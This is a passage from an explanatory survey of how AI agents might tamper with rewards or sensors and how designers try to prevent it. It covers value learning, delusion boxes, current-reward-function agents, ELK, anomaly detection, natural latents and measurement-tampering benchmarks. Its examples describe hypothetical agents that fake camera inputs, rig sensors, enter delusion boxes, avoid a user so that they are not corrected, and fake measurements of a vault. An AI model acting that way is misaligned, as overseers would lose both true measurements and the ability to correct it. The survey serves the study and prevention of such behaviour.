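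Turner also objected to the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-maximizers *by definition*, and he seems to be right. He reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented trained policies as reward maximizers in a talk that cited Cohen and colleagues. Their result is about an idealized agent that plans using its beliefs about reward, and a network trained with reward may work quite differently. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, took a middle position, writing that it is not a tautology that a system will optimize for reward, but that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

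*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study when they should appear. The model divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on local skill, such as knowing about fruit. Training strengthens whichever kind gets more reward, and each kind improves with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win from an equal start if it improves much faster.

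Habits learned in one environment carry over to similar ones, so training in more environments can change which habits the AI ends up with. If reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as skills specific to each task, it will dominate once the tasks are varied enough, even if the AI rarely reasoned that way at first. The rarer this reasoning was initially, the more varied the tasks must be. An AI trained only to fetch strawberries might do best by learning about strawberries, but if it trained on thousands of tasks, each with its own grader, working out what the grader will accept would help with all of them.

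The model assumes that practice at one kind of reasoning does not improve the other, which its author considers unrealistic. One commenter objected that it also ignores the extra work of reasoning about reward. If an AI needs the local skill anyway to satisfy the grader, training might simply improve that skill. The author proposes measuring these quantities in small experiments with language models before relying on the model's predictions.

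## Learning a utility function over states of the world

An agent trained with rewards can treat each reward as evidence about what its designers want, rather than as the goal itself, much as a new employee learns from a manager's praise which work matters. The designers of a value-learning agent don't specify its utility function in advance. The agent uses its observations to infer the right utility function over states of the world, and acts on its best guess in the meantime.

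### Reward as evidence

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed an alternative to reinforcement learning: an agent that learns its utility function. The agent starts with a set of possible utility functions and a probability for each. The forum discussion *value learners and wireheading* explains that the agent updates these probabilities from its history of observations and actions. It scores a possible future by averaging the utilities that the functions assign to it, weighted by each function's probability.

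Suppose the agent in the apricot problem thinks its designers are equally likely to want an apricot or a plum on the plate. The right fruit brings a reward 95% of the time and the wrong fruit 5% of the time. If the agent puts down a plum and receives a reward, its probability for "plum" rises from 50% to 95%. Now suppose it instead hangs up a picture, which brings a reward 95% of the time whichever fruit the designers want. A reward then leaves the probability at 50%. The agent gains nothing by hanging the picture, because doing so doesn't put fruit on the plate or help it learn which fruit the designers want.

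This works because the agent knows how the picture affects the reward. An agent that believed every reward came from the fruit on the plate would learn the wrong lesson. Taylor and colleagues list three things that the designers of a value learner have to specify:

- The type of the world state, meaning what a description of a situation contains. Here it includes the fruit on the plate and the picture.
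- A prior over utility functions, here 50% for each fruit.
- A value-learning model, which relates utility functions and changes of state to observations. Here it consists of the 95% and 5% figures and the effect of the picture.

Given these three, we can easily define an ideal agent that explores to learn the utility function and then maximizes it. Most of the difficulty is in supplying all three for a real task.

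### Utility from a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) starts from his concern for his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He was evaluating his mental model of the dogs, not anything he could see or hear. Because he cared about the dogs, he had a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

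Hibbard's agent likewise computes utility in two steps. It infers a model of the environment from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from the model's state. Since the model doesn't exist when the designers write the utility function, they have to describe what they want in a form that the agent can later match to part of its model. In one of Hibbard's examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find parts of its model that fit "John Smith" and "healthy", and if it can't, it fails or keeps looking.

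He illustrates the design with an environment that has three on-off variables. The agent can see two of them, and its goal is to name the value of the third, which is hidden. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance of taking the opposite value at each step. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, which gives it a simple delusion box.

As long as the agent watches, it can always answer correctly, because the unseen variable copies the value that a visible one had a step earlier. If it overwrites its observations, it has to rely on the pattern, and the unexpected changes accumulate, so after 100 steps it would be right only about 66% of the time. The agent's model predicts this, so the agent leaves the box alone.

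In this case the agent avoids the box because it needs the information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer gain from observing the environment, so it would have less reason to avoid a delusion, though it still wouldn't gain from one. He shows that two example agents avoid self-delusion but doesn't prove this for a broad class of agents.

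He also assumes that algorithms exist for matching descriptions to a learned model, but doesn't explain how they would work. His later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the utility function must depend on the agent's entire history, because the model does. What counts as a healthy John Smith can therefore change as the agent learns, even if the designers' description stays the same.

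### A chess player that loses on purpose

Learning a utility function also gives an agent a new way to cheat. If the agent expects its future observations to shape its goal, it may try to arrange observations that give it a goal that is easy to achieve. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines when agents have a reason to interfere with their own learning like this, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason.

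Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show how serious the problem is for an agent that learns from rewards. In their model, a judge sees the state of the world and sends a reward equal to its true utility. The reward reaches the agent through a sensor, which the agent may have altered. The agent scores an action a by

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × P(u | s, r) × u(s),

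summed over all states s, rewards r and utility functions u. P(s | a) and P(r | s) are its predictions of the next state and of the reward it will see there. P(u | s, r) is what it will then believe about the utility function.

Everitt and Hutter prove that V(a) equals the expected reward, even though the last term in its formula is the utility of a state. When the agent sees reward r in state s, it keeps only the utility functions that assign r to s, so the average utility of s is also r. An agent that maximizes V(a) therefore has the same incentive to tamper with its sensor as an ordinary reward maximizer.

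Their example is a chess-playing agent that considers two utility functions. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The first has probability 2/3 and assigns −1 to a lost game, while the second has probability 1/3 and assigns 1 to a lost game. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to always read 1. Only the second function can explain a reward of 1 after a lost game, so the agent would become certain of that function. It would therefore value losing with a rigged sensor at 1 and a neutral position at 0.

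Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's actions. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to, it expects each reward with the probability implied by its current beliefs about the utility function. After a lost game, those beliefs imply a reward of 1 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. With the sensor fixed at 1, the agent expects a reward of 1 with certainty, so the restriction rules this action out. If it loses with a working sensor, the score is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

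They compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Looking tells you whether there is any, but your decision to look shouldn't make milk more likely. If you plan to hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes, you know in advance what you will see, so seeing it tells you nothing about whether there is milk. One advantage of the restriction is that designers do not have to list the forms of tampering, because the agent only has to compare two of its own predictions.

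They also tested the design in a small simulation with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions. The sensor could report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, always read −3, or always read 3. A reward maximizer always chose a state where the sensor read 3. The restricted agent inferred its prior over ten utility functions from two states in which the sensor was known to be accurate. Under most settings, the restriction allowed it to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

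The restriction can still allow some tampering. If the chess player thought its two utility functions equally likely, the restriction would allow a sensor that swapped 1 and −1, because the agent would expect each reward half the time with or without the swap. It would then learn the wrong function. Everitt and Hutter reply that the agent gains nothing from such a sensor and that tampering seldom happens without deliberate effort. This seems reasonable for an agent alone with its sensor, but someone else could still swap the signal.

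### What designers still have to supply

All three designs direct the agent toward states of the world, but each depends on something that its designers have to provide:

| Design | State of the world | Possible utility functions | Link from observations to utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewey | Designers specify its type | Designers give a prior | Designers say how each history changes the probabilities |
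| Hibbard | The agent learns a model | Designers describe what they want | An algorithm matches the description to the model |
| Everitt and Hutter | Designers specify its type | Designers give a prior that agrees with the agent's reward predictions | A reward r in state s rules out functions that do not give s the value r |

Everitt and Hutter make the most progress on linking what the agent observes to a utility function, because they give a simple rule for treating a reward as evidence about that function. Taylor and colleagues point out that Everitt and Hutter don't specify the type of state or the prior over utility functions. Everitt and Hutter's theorem also covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

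Designers need to choose the prior over utility functions carefully because, as Everitt and Hutter warn, some utility functions directly reward self-delusion. If the prior includes a function that rewards the sensor reading 1, an agent that learned this function would tamper with the sensor. Designers could allow only functions that ignore the sensor, but they would then need to know which part of the agent's state representation describes the sensor, and this may be very hard to find out in a neural network. The agent also needs a way to carry its utility function over if its ontology changes.

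### Measuring the distance to a sandwich

Designers could avoid writing a prior by showing the system a single example of success. Taylor and colleagues propose this for a system that should put a sandwich in a room. A person puts a sandwich there while the system observes, and the designers record the state of the world that the system then infers. The system's task is to bring about states similar to this goal state, G.

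A full state contains far too much detail for a direct comparison, including the position of every crumb. Taylor and colleagues therefore use a function φ that reduces each state to a short list of numbers, or features. The utility of a state S is the negative of its distance from G in terms of these features:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖.

Whether this works depends on which features φ keeps. Taylor and colleagues consider three states:

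- In state A, the system has just put a real sandwich in the room.
- In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked a person into pressing the button.
- In state C, it has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a delusion box that simulates a room with a sandwich.

The camera, the scale and the button give the same readings in states A and B, so features that describe only the current readings would not distinguish the two states. But if the system moved the camera, it would see a sandwich in state A and the edge of the paper in state B. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest choosing φ so that it helps predict what the system would observe after various actions.

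Suppose φ's two features are the chance of seeing a sandwich after moving the camera and the chance of feeling bread after prodding the object with a robot arm. Both are 1 in the goal state.

| State | Sees a sandwich | Feels bread | Distance from G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (real sandwich) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| B (picture and rock) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.27 |
| C (delusion box) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The system now prefers A to B by a wide margin. But the system designs the delusion box itself, and can make it respond to every future action as a real room would. If the system moves the simulated camera, it sees a simulated sandwich, and if it prods the sandwich, it feels bread. Since C and A lead to the same observations, features chosen to predict observations can't distinguish them. Kosoy's instrumental states have the same limitation.

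Taylor and colleagues note that a system has little incentive to build a virtual world when making a sandwich is easier. The incentive is stronger when the real task is very hard, such as curing a disease.

### Slow features

State C differs from A in its past. Just before the system entered the box, it could still have looked at the real room and found no sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest using this difference by allowing φ to change only a little between steps. They call these "slow" features, which other researchers had already used in reinforcement learning.

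Suppose that just before the system enters the box, it has a 20% chance of seeing a sandwich if it moves the camera and a 20% chance of feeling bread if it uses the arm, because the box might switch on before either test finishes. Its features are then (0.2, 0.2), and its distance from G is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13. If features can move at most 0.3 in a step, state C is at least 1.13 − 0.3 = 0.83 from G. The utility of C is therefore at most −0.83, while the utility of state A, which contains the real sandwich, is −0.10.

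This is an application of the triangle inequality, by which going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The slow features wrongly predict what the system will observe inside the box, but these errors allow them to distinguish C from A.

A system could get around the limit by taking over its sensors in stages, for example by mixing a little more simulated video into the camera feed at each step. If the features start at a distance of 1.13 from G, the limit keeps them at least 0.83 away after one step, 0.53 after two and 0.23 after three. After four steps, it no longer keeps them away from G. Even if the system entered the box suddenly, the features could drift toward G while it stayed there, as long as its state kept changing, for example by recording how long the box had been on.

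The limit also penalizes genuine success that happens quickly. Suppose the room is empty, with features (0, 0), and a courier puts a real sandwich on the table in a single step. The empty room is about 1.41 from G, so the features can get no closer to G than 1.11 on that step. The real sandwich would score at most −1.11, which is worse than the −0.83 the box might score.

The designers' demonstration could cause the opposite problem. If the person who created the goal state put the sandwich down in one step, φ has to map the room as it was just before that step to a point within 0.3 of G. A room without a sandwich would then score at least −0.3, and a delusion box entered from such a room could score even better.

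So the repair depends on real success being gradual and deception being sudden, which may often be true. When a robot carries a sandwich across a room, its predictions about what it could see and touch can change in stages. But designers can't rely on this, and shorter time steps don't solve the problem because they also give a deceptive system more steps. A softer rule that allowed the courier an occasional large jump would also allow a system to jump into a delusion box. Taylor and colleagues thought the approach worth exploring, but said it still needed a formal definition and experiments.

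### Judging plans by the current reward function

Designers can also keep the reward function and change how the agent uses it. An ordinary reinforcement learner prefers a plan that rewrites the program computing its reward, if the new program will pay more. Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite their own code. His solution was to have the agent simulate the future states a plan would lead to and score them with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization. Instead of the total

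Σ R(S_t; Θ_t),

where Θ_t is the reward function that will be in place at time t, the agent maximizes

Σ R(S_t; Θ_now).

Rewriting the reward function to always return the maximum does not raise a plan's score, because the agent still scores the resulting states with the old function. Similarly, someone who wants to write a good novel has no reason to take a pill that would make them proud of a blank page.

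Everitt and colleagues test the idea on a version of their grid with rocks and diamonds. By stepping on two of the squares, the agent can change whether rocks and diamonds are worth 1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks and penalize diamonds. If the agent crosses the square where the user stands, the user corrects both settings.

An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both values to 1 and collects everything. A current-reward-function agent's behavior depends on how it treats future changes to its reward function. If it takes them into account, it predicts that a correction would stop it from collecting rocks, so it avoids the user. If it plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out. Its route crosses the user's square, so it gets the correction and then collects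 diamonds.

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can push all of them into the goal area. Once the agent has finished, it receives these rewards at each step:

| Agent | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, takes future changes into account | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores future changes | 1 | 1 |

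The agent that protects its reward function does worst by the designers' standard, even though it never tampers with the settings. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users correct it. An agent that ignores future changes can behave inconsistently. For example, it may spend an hour collecting rocks and then, after a correction, spend another hour removing them.

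These results need assumptions that may not hold. The reward function must influence the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. An agent that takes future changes into account may also tamper with its reward function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that learns the intended reward function directly, as Dewey's does. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as it can, because it expects to learn from the correction. It has no reason to make the user say anything false, but it may be too eager for information. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user. Its designers also have to specify how the user's feedback relates to the intended rewards, because the agent never observes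 those rewards and so can't learn the relationship from its data.

### Faked inputs

Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't remove the incentive to falsify its input. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If it covers all four squares with them and walks to the goal area, its current reward function counts four diamonds. In the apricot problem, an agent that judged plans this way would have no reason to write a number into its reward channel, but it would still hang up the picture.

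Everitt and colleagues discuss two solutions. One uses a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history. If some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, the function could give reward only when the agent acts in exactly that way. In the grid, for example, it could reward the agent for going up one square, going right one square and stopping. This shows that a suitable reward function exists, but designers who already knew the right actions could simply program them.

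Hibbard's solution is more practical. The reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as input instead of the camera image. An agent that tapes a fake diamond to its lens knows it did so, and its belief about the number of real diamonds doesn't change.

For this to work, the reward function has to read the beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores a 90% chance of a diamond as (0.9, 0.1), and later training reverses the order to (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still reads the first number would interpret this as a 10% chance and encourage the opposite behavior. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores future changes to its predictive model has no reason to cause such a change. But they assume that the reward function can determine from the beliefs whether the agent has completed the task. ARC's reporter has to do something similar when it answers questions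 about the diamond in the vault.

The agent also needs beliefs about diamonds. If it learns its model by predicting observations, it has a reason to represent the real diamonds only if some possible future observation could reveal them. This condition holds in the grid, because the agent can clear its lens and look again, but it would fail inside a delusion box that the agent could never leave.

Belief-based rewards can be combined with current-reward-function optimization. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the resulting agent would have no incentive to tamper with either its reward function or that function's inputs. The designers would still have to write a reward function that captures the task. In the 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues wrote that an important next step was to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them. They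 pointed to REALab, a framework for tampering experiments that Kumar and colleagues published in 2020. The argument by Everitt and colleagues rests on causal diagrams and the grid examples, and Everitt and Hutter's simulation had only 20 states, so neither shows how the designs would perform in large neural networks.

### Training an agent not to tamper

A more direct approach is to punish tampering during training and hope the agent learns a general rule. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a way to do this in the clamped apricot problem. The designers widen the agent's range of actions several times, each time adding an easier way to get the reward R without an apricot. At first, an extra signal Q indicates when the agent has earned its reward by a fake method. Later they turn Q off and keep widening the agent's options.

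For example, the agent might first gain access to printed pictures, then to wax fruit, and then to the observer's button, with Q marking each trick as fake. Once Q is off, the designers let the agent reach the wiring. If the agent leaves the wiring alone and uses its new reach to place apricots more reliably, it may have learned to pursue the apricots that R was meant to indicate.

As in the original toy problem, the agent has to get better at placing apricots as its options grow. It must also be able to interfere with Q at some point, since otherwise Q would be a perfectly secure sensor.

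Yudkowsky thought this approach was much closer to something researchers could try with 2016 software than any method for identifying the apricot as a cause of the agent's percepts. But he suspected that it might only train the agent to avoid causing a particular kind of interference. The agent could still be pursuing a sensory goal, with an added rule against certain ways of achieving it.

He suggested a case in which someone else interferes with the reward. Suppose a visitor hangs a picture of an apricot in front of the camera. An agent that wants an apricot on the plate would still put one there, and might take the picture down to see what it was doing. An agent that wants the reward and has learned not to fake it could leave the picture up, since it is already receiving the reward and has done nothing that Q ever marked as fake. Both agents might have behaved perfectly throughout training,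 because Q only punished tricks that the agent itself had played.

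## Picking out the intended cause inside a world model

When the visitor hangs a picture of an apricot in front of the camera, an agent that correctly predicts the next image has probably represented the picture somewhere in its world model. Designers who could read that part of the model would know that the plate was empty. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and researchers now call it by that title, or ELK for short. To solve it, designers have to find the part of the model that represents the apricot and distinguish it from the part that represents somebody's view of the apricot.

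### The diamond and the reporter

The AI in the ELK report has to guard the diamond as well as predict the security video. It searches through many plans, predicts the video for each one, and carries out a plan whose video looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to understand, and a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake may lead to a perfect video.

The reporter answers questions about the diamond, and the designers can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as the clumsy plans of a weaker AI. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which converts the AI's variables into human ones. For example, if the AI tracks what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. They want to avoid a *human simulator*, which answers as a person watching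 the video would.

| What happens | Used in training? | Translator's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which the designers cannot label. If people make mistakes in the other rows, training will favor the simulator, for the same reason that labels favor downstream concepts.

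Better training data helps only up to a point. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses, and a person operating the vault exploits one of them to try to fool an observer, then labels the result. An observer who thinks of only a few weaknesses will miss the attack, so a reporter that simulates that observer will give the wrong answer. But the reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100. If AI assistants teach the operator new science, the reporter can simulate an observer who knows that science too. That simulated observer would still miss an attack that relies on a property of transistors that neither the operator nor the assistants understood.

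The designers could also favor simple reporters, but this may select the translator only when the AI's model is small. A translator has to locate only a few concepts in the AI's model, while a simulator needs a whole model of a person. The model of a person has a fixed size, but the translator may become more complicated as the AI's model grows. If a simulator takes 10 million bits to describe, a preference for simplicity would select a 1-million-bit translator for a small predictor but reject a 100-million-bit translator for a large one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu saw more hope in limiting the reporter's computing time, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. They could not rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough for this to make the translator faster than the simulator.

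### Gliders in the Game of Life

Another approach is to ask why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes finding the normal reason for this prediction in cases without tampering, and checking whether the same reason applies in a new case. If it doesn't, the system flags the case as anomalous, even if the video looks normal.

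The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that change according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Two sensors, A and B, sit 25 cells apart on a diagonal and fire when their cell is alive. A glider that crosses A therefore crosses B 100 steps later.

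The scientists in the example see only the sensor readings and don't know the rules. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow 100 steps later on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The scientists observe this "A-B pattern" on 0.01% of steps, 100 times as often. They suspect that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it is.

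They train a model that reproduces the sensor readings, including the extra A-B patterns. Suppose the model contains a simulated grid that starts with 10% of its cells alive at random and runs for 1,000 steps. The model now contains gliders but no variable labeled "glider".

To find them, a program looks for an argument that predicts how often A-B patterns occur. The simplest argument treats all cells as independent. It predicts that the share of live cells falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two, with no connection between A and B. A better argument adds the effect of gliders. A glider's five cells appear at a given place with a probability of about 0.004%, the path ahead is probably empty, and the rules then carry the glider through A and B. This raises the predicted frequency of A-B patterns from 0.0001% to about 0.004%. That is still less than half the observed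 frequency, but the argument is deliberately simple and would be easy to improve.

The program can use this argument as a detector. Given a new A-B pattern, it checks whether a glider formed in the simulated grid and had a clear path. Nobody has to inspect or understand the grid, which matters for a model with trillions of parameters. But it may be much harder to tell whether an argument applies to a particular case in such a model, and the Alignment Research Center was tentatively optimistic that this could be done.

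### Explanations that leave a case out

Gliders may not be the only cause of A-B patterns. An "acorn", a small pattern that grows for a long time, might occasionally set off both sensors. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the two sensors, and acorns account for the other 0.01%. Under an argument that included both, acorns would also qualify.

The center proposes considering every argument that explains at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data, and flagging a new case if *any* of these arguments fails to cover it. An argument about gliders alone explains 99.99%, so the program flags every pattern that an acorn causes. It would also flag a machine built to make the scientists believe in a glider, since such machines explain almost none of the correlation in training.

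This rule has a loophole that could make it flag everything. For any new case, even an ordinary glider, we can pick 12 unrelated facts about its grid, each of which is true half the time. All 12 are true together in only about 0.02% of training cases. An argument that covers gliders except when these 12 facts hold therefore leaves out the new case but still explains more than 99.9% of the correlation. The center hopes to exclude such arguments by their structure. If an argument's reasoning about gliders never uses the 12 facts, the argument should count as covering the new case anyway.

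### The latest common cause

Even without the loophole, the detector would reject some real gliders, such as those from a glider gun, a pattern that produces one glider after another. The argument from training is based on how gliders normally form, by chance at the start, so it doesn't apply to gliders from a gun. The scientists could add labeled examples of guns to their data, but guns might appear only in worlds with advanced AI systems that could also fool the labelers.

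The scientists need to separate the glider from its history. Both sensors fire because of the glider, and both also fire because of the gun that made it. The glider is the *latest* common cause, the last thing that the chains of causes leading to A and B share. The center suggests looking for arguments that explain three facts together:

- A-B patterns are common in the training data.
- Sensor A fired in the new case.
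- Sensor B fired in the new case.

The program flags the new case if any such argument fails to explain the A-B *connection*. If the glider came from a gun, an argument that explains why B fired has to establish that a glider crossed A and met nothing on the way to B. The argument from training already shows that this leads to an A-B pattern, so the connection follows and the program accepts the case. If one glider crossed A and a different one crossed B, an argument could explain each reading separately without connecting them, and the program would flag the case.

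If all of this works, the program should also reject a glider that hits debris and disappears just as another forms nearby and heads for B. It should accept a glider that reaches B because some machine cleared its path, though this depends on exactly how the scientists specify what they are looking for. The center was not sure that the proposal would work. A correlation is a fact about many cases, and it isn't obvious what it means to explain one in a single case.

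*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ordinary data, using causal graphs that represent a quantity and its readout separately. A measurement anomaly replaces only the readout, as when somebody holds a thermometer against a lamp. A mechanistic anomaly, in the paper's sense, replaces the process that produces the quantity itself, so it can also affect everything downstream of that quantity. A hacked sensor is a measurement anomaly, and a glider gun is a mechanistic one because it changes how the glider comes about. The scientists want to reject the hacked sensor and keep the gun, but a detector that flags anything unusual rejects both.

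### Which strawberries count

The center applies the same method to Yudkowsky's strawberry. People notice that a certain shape, a red color, a green stem, seeds and a flavor tend to occur together, and a strawberry is whatever normally causes this pattern. The system accepts that a strawberry is on the plate if it predicts all these observations and every argument that explains 99.9999% of the correlation in training also covers this case.

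| Object on the plate | Strawberry? | Why its properties occur together |
|---|---|---|
| An imitation that looks and tastes right | No | Somebody designed it to pass for a strawberry |
| An atom-by-atom copy | No | A machine copied all the properties |
| A berry grown from a synthesized copy of a strawberry's genome | No | Somebody sequenced the genes and put them together again |
| A berry that a robot picked in a field | Yes | It grew in the usual way and stayed intact |
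| A berry that was smashed on the way and rebuilt | Probably not | The repair restored them |

Picking out the robot's strawberry may also require the latest common cause, because if robots never picked strawberries in training, a strawberry delivered by a robot is as unusual as a glider gun.

Whether these verdicts are right depends on what the user wants the strawberry for. Someone who wants dessert has no reason to refuse an atom-by-atom copy. The glider post's author first thought that rejecting the copy was a bug, but later decided it was exactly right. If you ask an AI to move you across town, you don't want it to kill you and put a perfect copy of you at the destination. That is a good reason to care about a person's history, and perhaps a painting's, but a weak reason to care about a snack's. The method can't distinguish users who care about an object's history from users who don't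 unless they describe what they want differently.

A mistaken rejection does little harm when an ordinary strawberry is available, since the robot can fetch that one instead. It is more serious when only something new can complete the task. Suppose an AI finds a cure for a disease from which nobody has ever recovered. The patient's test results look healthy for a reason that never occurred in training. A detector that includes how patients usually became healthy would flag the cured patient. One that picks out the latest common cause would accept the cure, because the patient's health causes the good results regardless of how the patient became healthy.

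The method also requires examples with almost no errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 labeled scenes, User1 had accidentally included 15 convincing fakes. An argument about real strawberries alone would leave out roughly 1.5% of the scenes, far more than the one in a million that the threshold allows. Every acceptable argument would therefore have to cover the fakes, and the system would accept the next fake of the same kind. The users could lower the threshold to 98%, but then an argument could also leave out white strawberries if they made up 1.5% of the scenes. The center proposes making the observations so strict that almost no fake in the training data passes, for instance by including taste.

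### Natural latents

The center's method looks for a cause inside one model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. The paper returns to Wentworth's pointers problem and gives mathematical conditions for solving part of it.

They consider two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that is supposed to explain what the observations have in common. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

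- *Mediation*: once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In the approximate version, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most some small number ε, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

For example, you can estimate the temperature of a gas in a sealed container from any small region of the gas. Once you know the temperature, the details of one region contain almost no further information about a distant one.

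A variable can satisfy mediation exactly but redundancy only roughly. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Mediation holds exactly for the bias, because someone who knew it would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. Redundancy holds only roughly, because 1,000 tosses determine the bias only to within about 0.03.

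A cruder variable is whether the first batch contained more heads or more tails. The second batch nearly always reveals this too, so the variable comes close to satisfying redundancy. The answer is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time and leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is roughly 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell calculate 0.058. But the variable does not satisfy mediation. Even if you know that the first batch was mostly heads, learning that it had 900 heads rather than 510 changes what you expect from the second.

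By their first theorem, any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. In the approximate version, it does so to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For the coin, the bias therefore determines the majority to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

### Translating between two models

The second theorem is about translating between a user's concepts and an AI's. Suppose a crate of apricots is either all ripe or all unripe, and a user and an AI both see photographs of two apricots from it. Ripeness is the only thing that connects the photographs, and each photograph clearly shows it. Ripeness is then a natural latent for the user. The AI may have no concept of ripeness and instead use variables such as harvest dates and orchard temperatures. But if its variables fully explain why the photographs match, they must determine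 whether the apricots are ripe. Otherwise the first photograph would contain information about the second that was missing from the AI's variables.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent guarantees the user a translation whatever variables the AI uses. The AI could use the entire first photograph as its latent variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. So the user's concept must be recoverable from the first photograph alone, and by the same argument from the second alone.

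The theorems assume that the user and the AI make the same predictions about the two observations, though they may disagree about other things. They also assume that both divide what they see into the same two parts, and that each has variables that explain the whole connection between those parts. A natural latent must also exist, which is not always the case. The glider is a poor candidate if the two observations are single sensor readings. When A fires, B fires 100 steps later only 10% of the time, so A's reading alone is not enough to tell whether a glider is on its way to B.

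The theorems guarantee that a translation exists, but it could be very complicated. For example, if an AI's latent variable is an entire photograph, that variable determines ripeness, but somebody still has to build a classifier that reads ripeness from it. In the vault, training could produce a human simulator even if a translation of "the diamond is in the room" exists. Wentworth and Lorell add that people and AI systems would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

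The choice of observations matters too. If wax apricots look just like real ones, the natural latent that connects two camera images may be the *appearance* of an apricot. Replacing one image with a bite of the fruit would exclude wax. The center included flavor among its strawberry observations for the same reason.

There is some reason to hope that minds converge on such concepts without being told to. Wentworth and Lorell point out that young children learn a word from a few examples, so they must have worked out most of the possible meanings before they hear it. They also cite evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations.

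### Tampering with measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from Redwood Research, introduced an early test of whether designers can use a model's knowledge in this way. It contains four datasets in which each text comes with several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome. In a trusted set, the measurements always match the truth. A larger untrusted set includes some *fake positives*, where every measurement indicates success but the outcome did not occur. The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements into one that distinguishes real positives from fake ones, without using any true labels for the untrusted set.

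One of the datasets is a software version of the vault. Each example is a short Python program that starts with a diamond in a list. A protector and a robber then run commands that may change the list. The program takes three measurements of the vault's contents: the greatest shine of any item, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector rewrites the code for the shine and description measurements, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

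The training data for each version of this dataset contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. The untrusted programs include 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fake ones, so when all the measurements indicate a diamond in an untrusted program, they are wrong 20% of the time. The measurements disagree in another 3,000 untrusted programs. One technique treats these as examples of failed tampering and trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to recognize them, in the hope that it will also recognize successful tampering.

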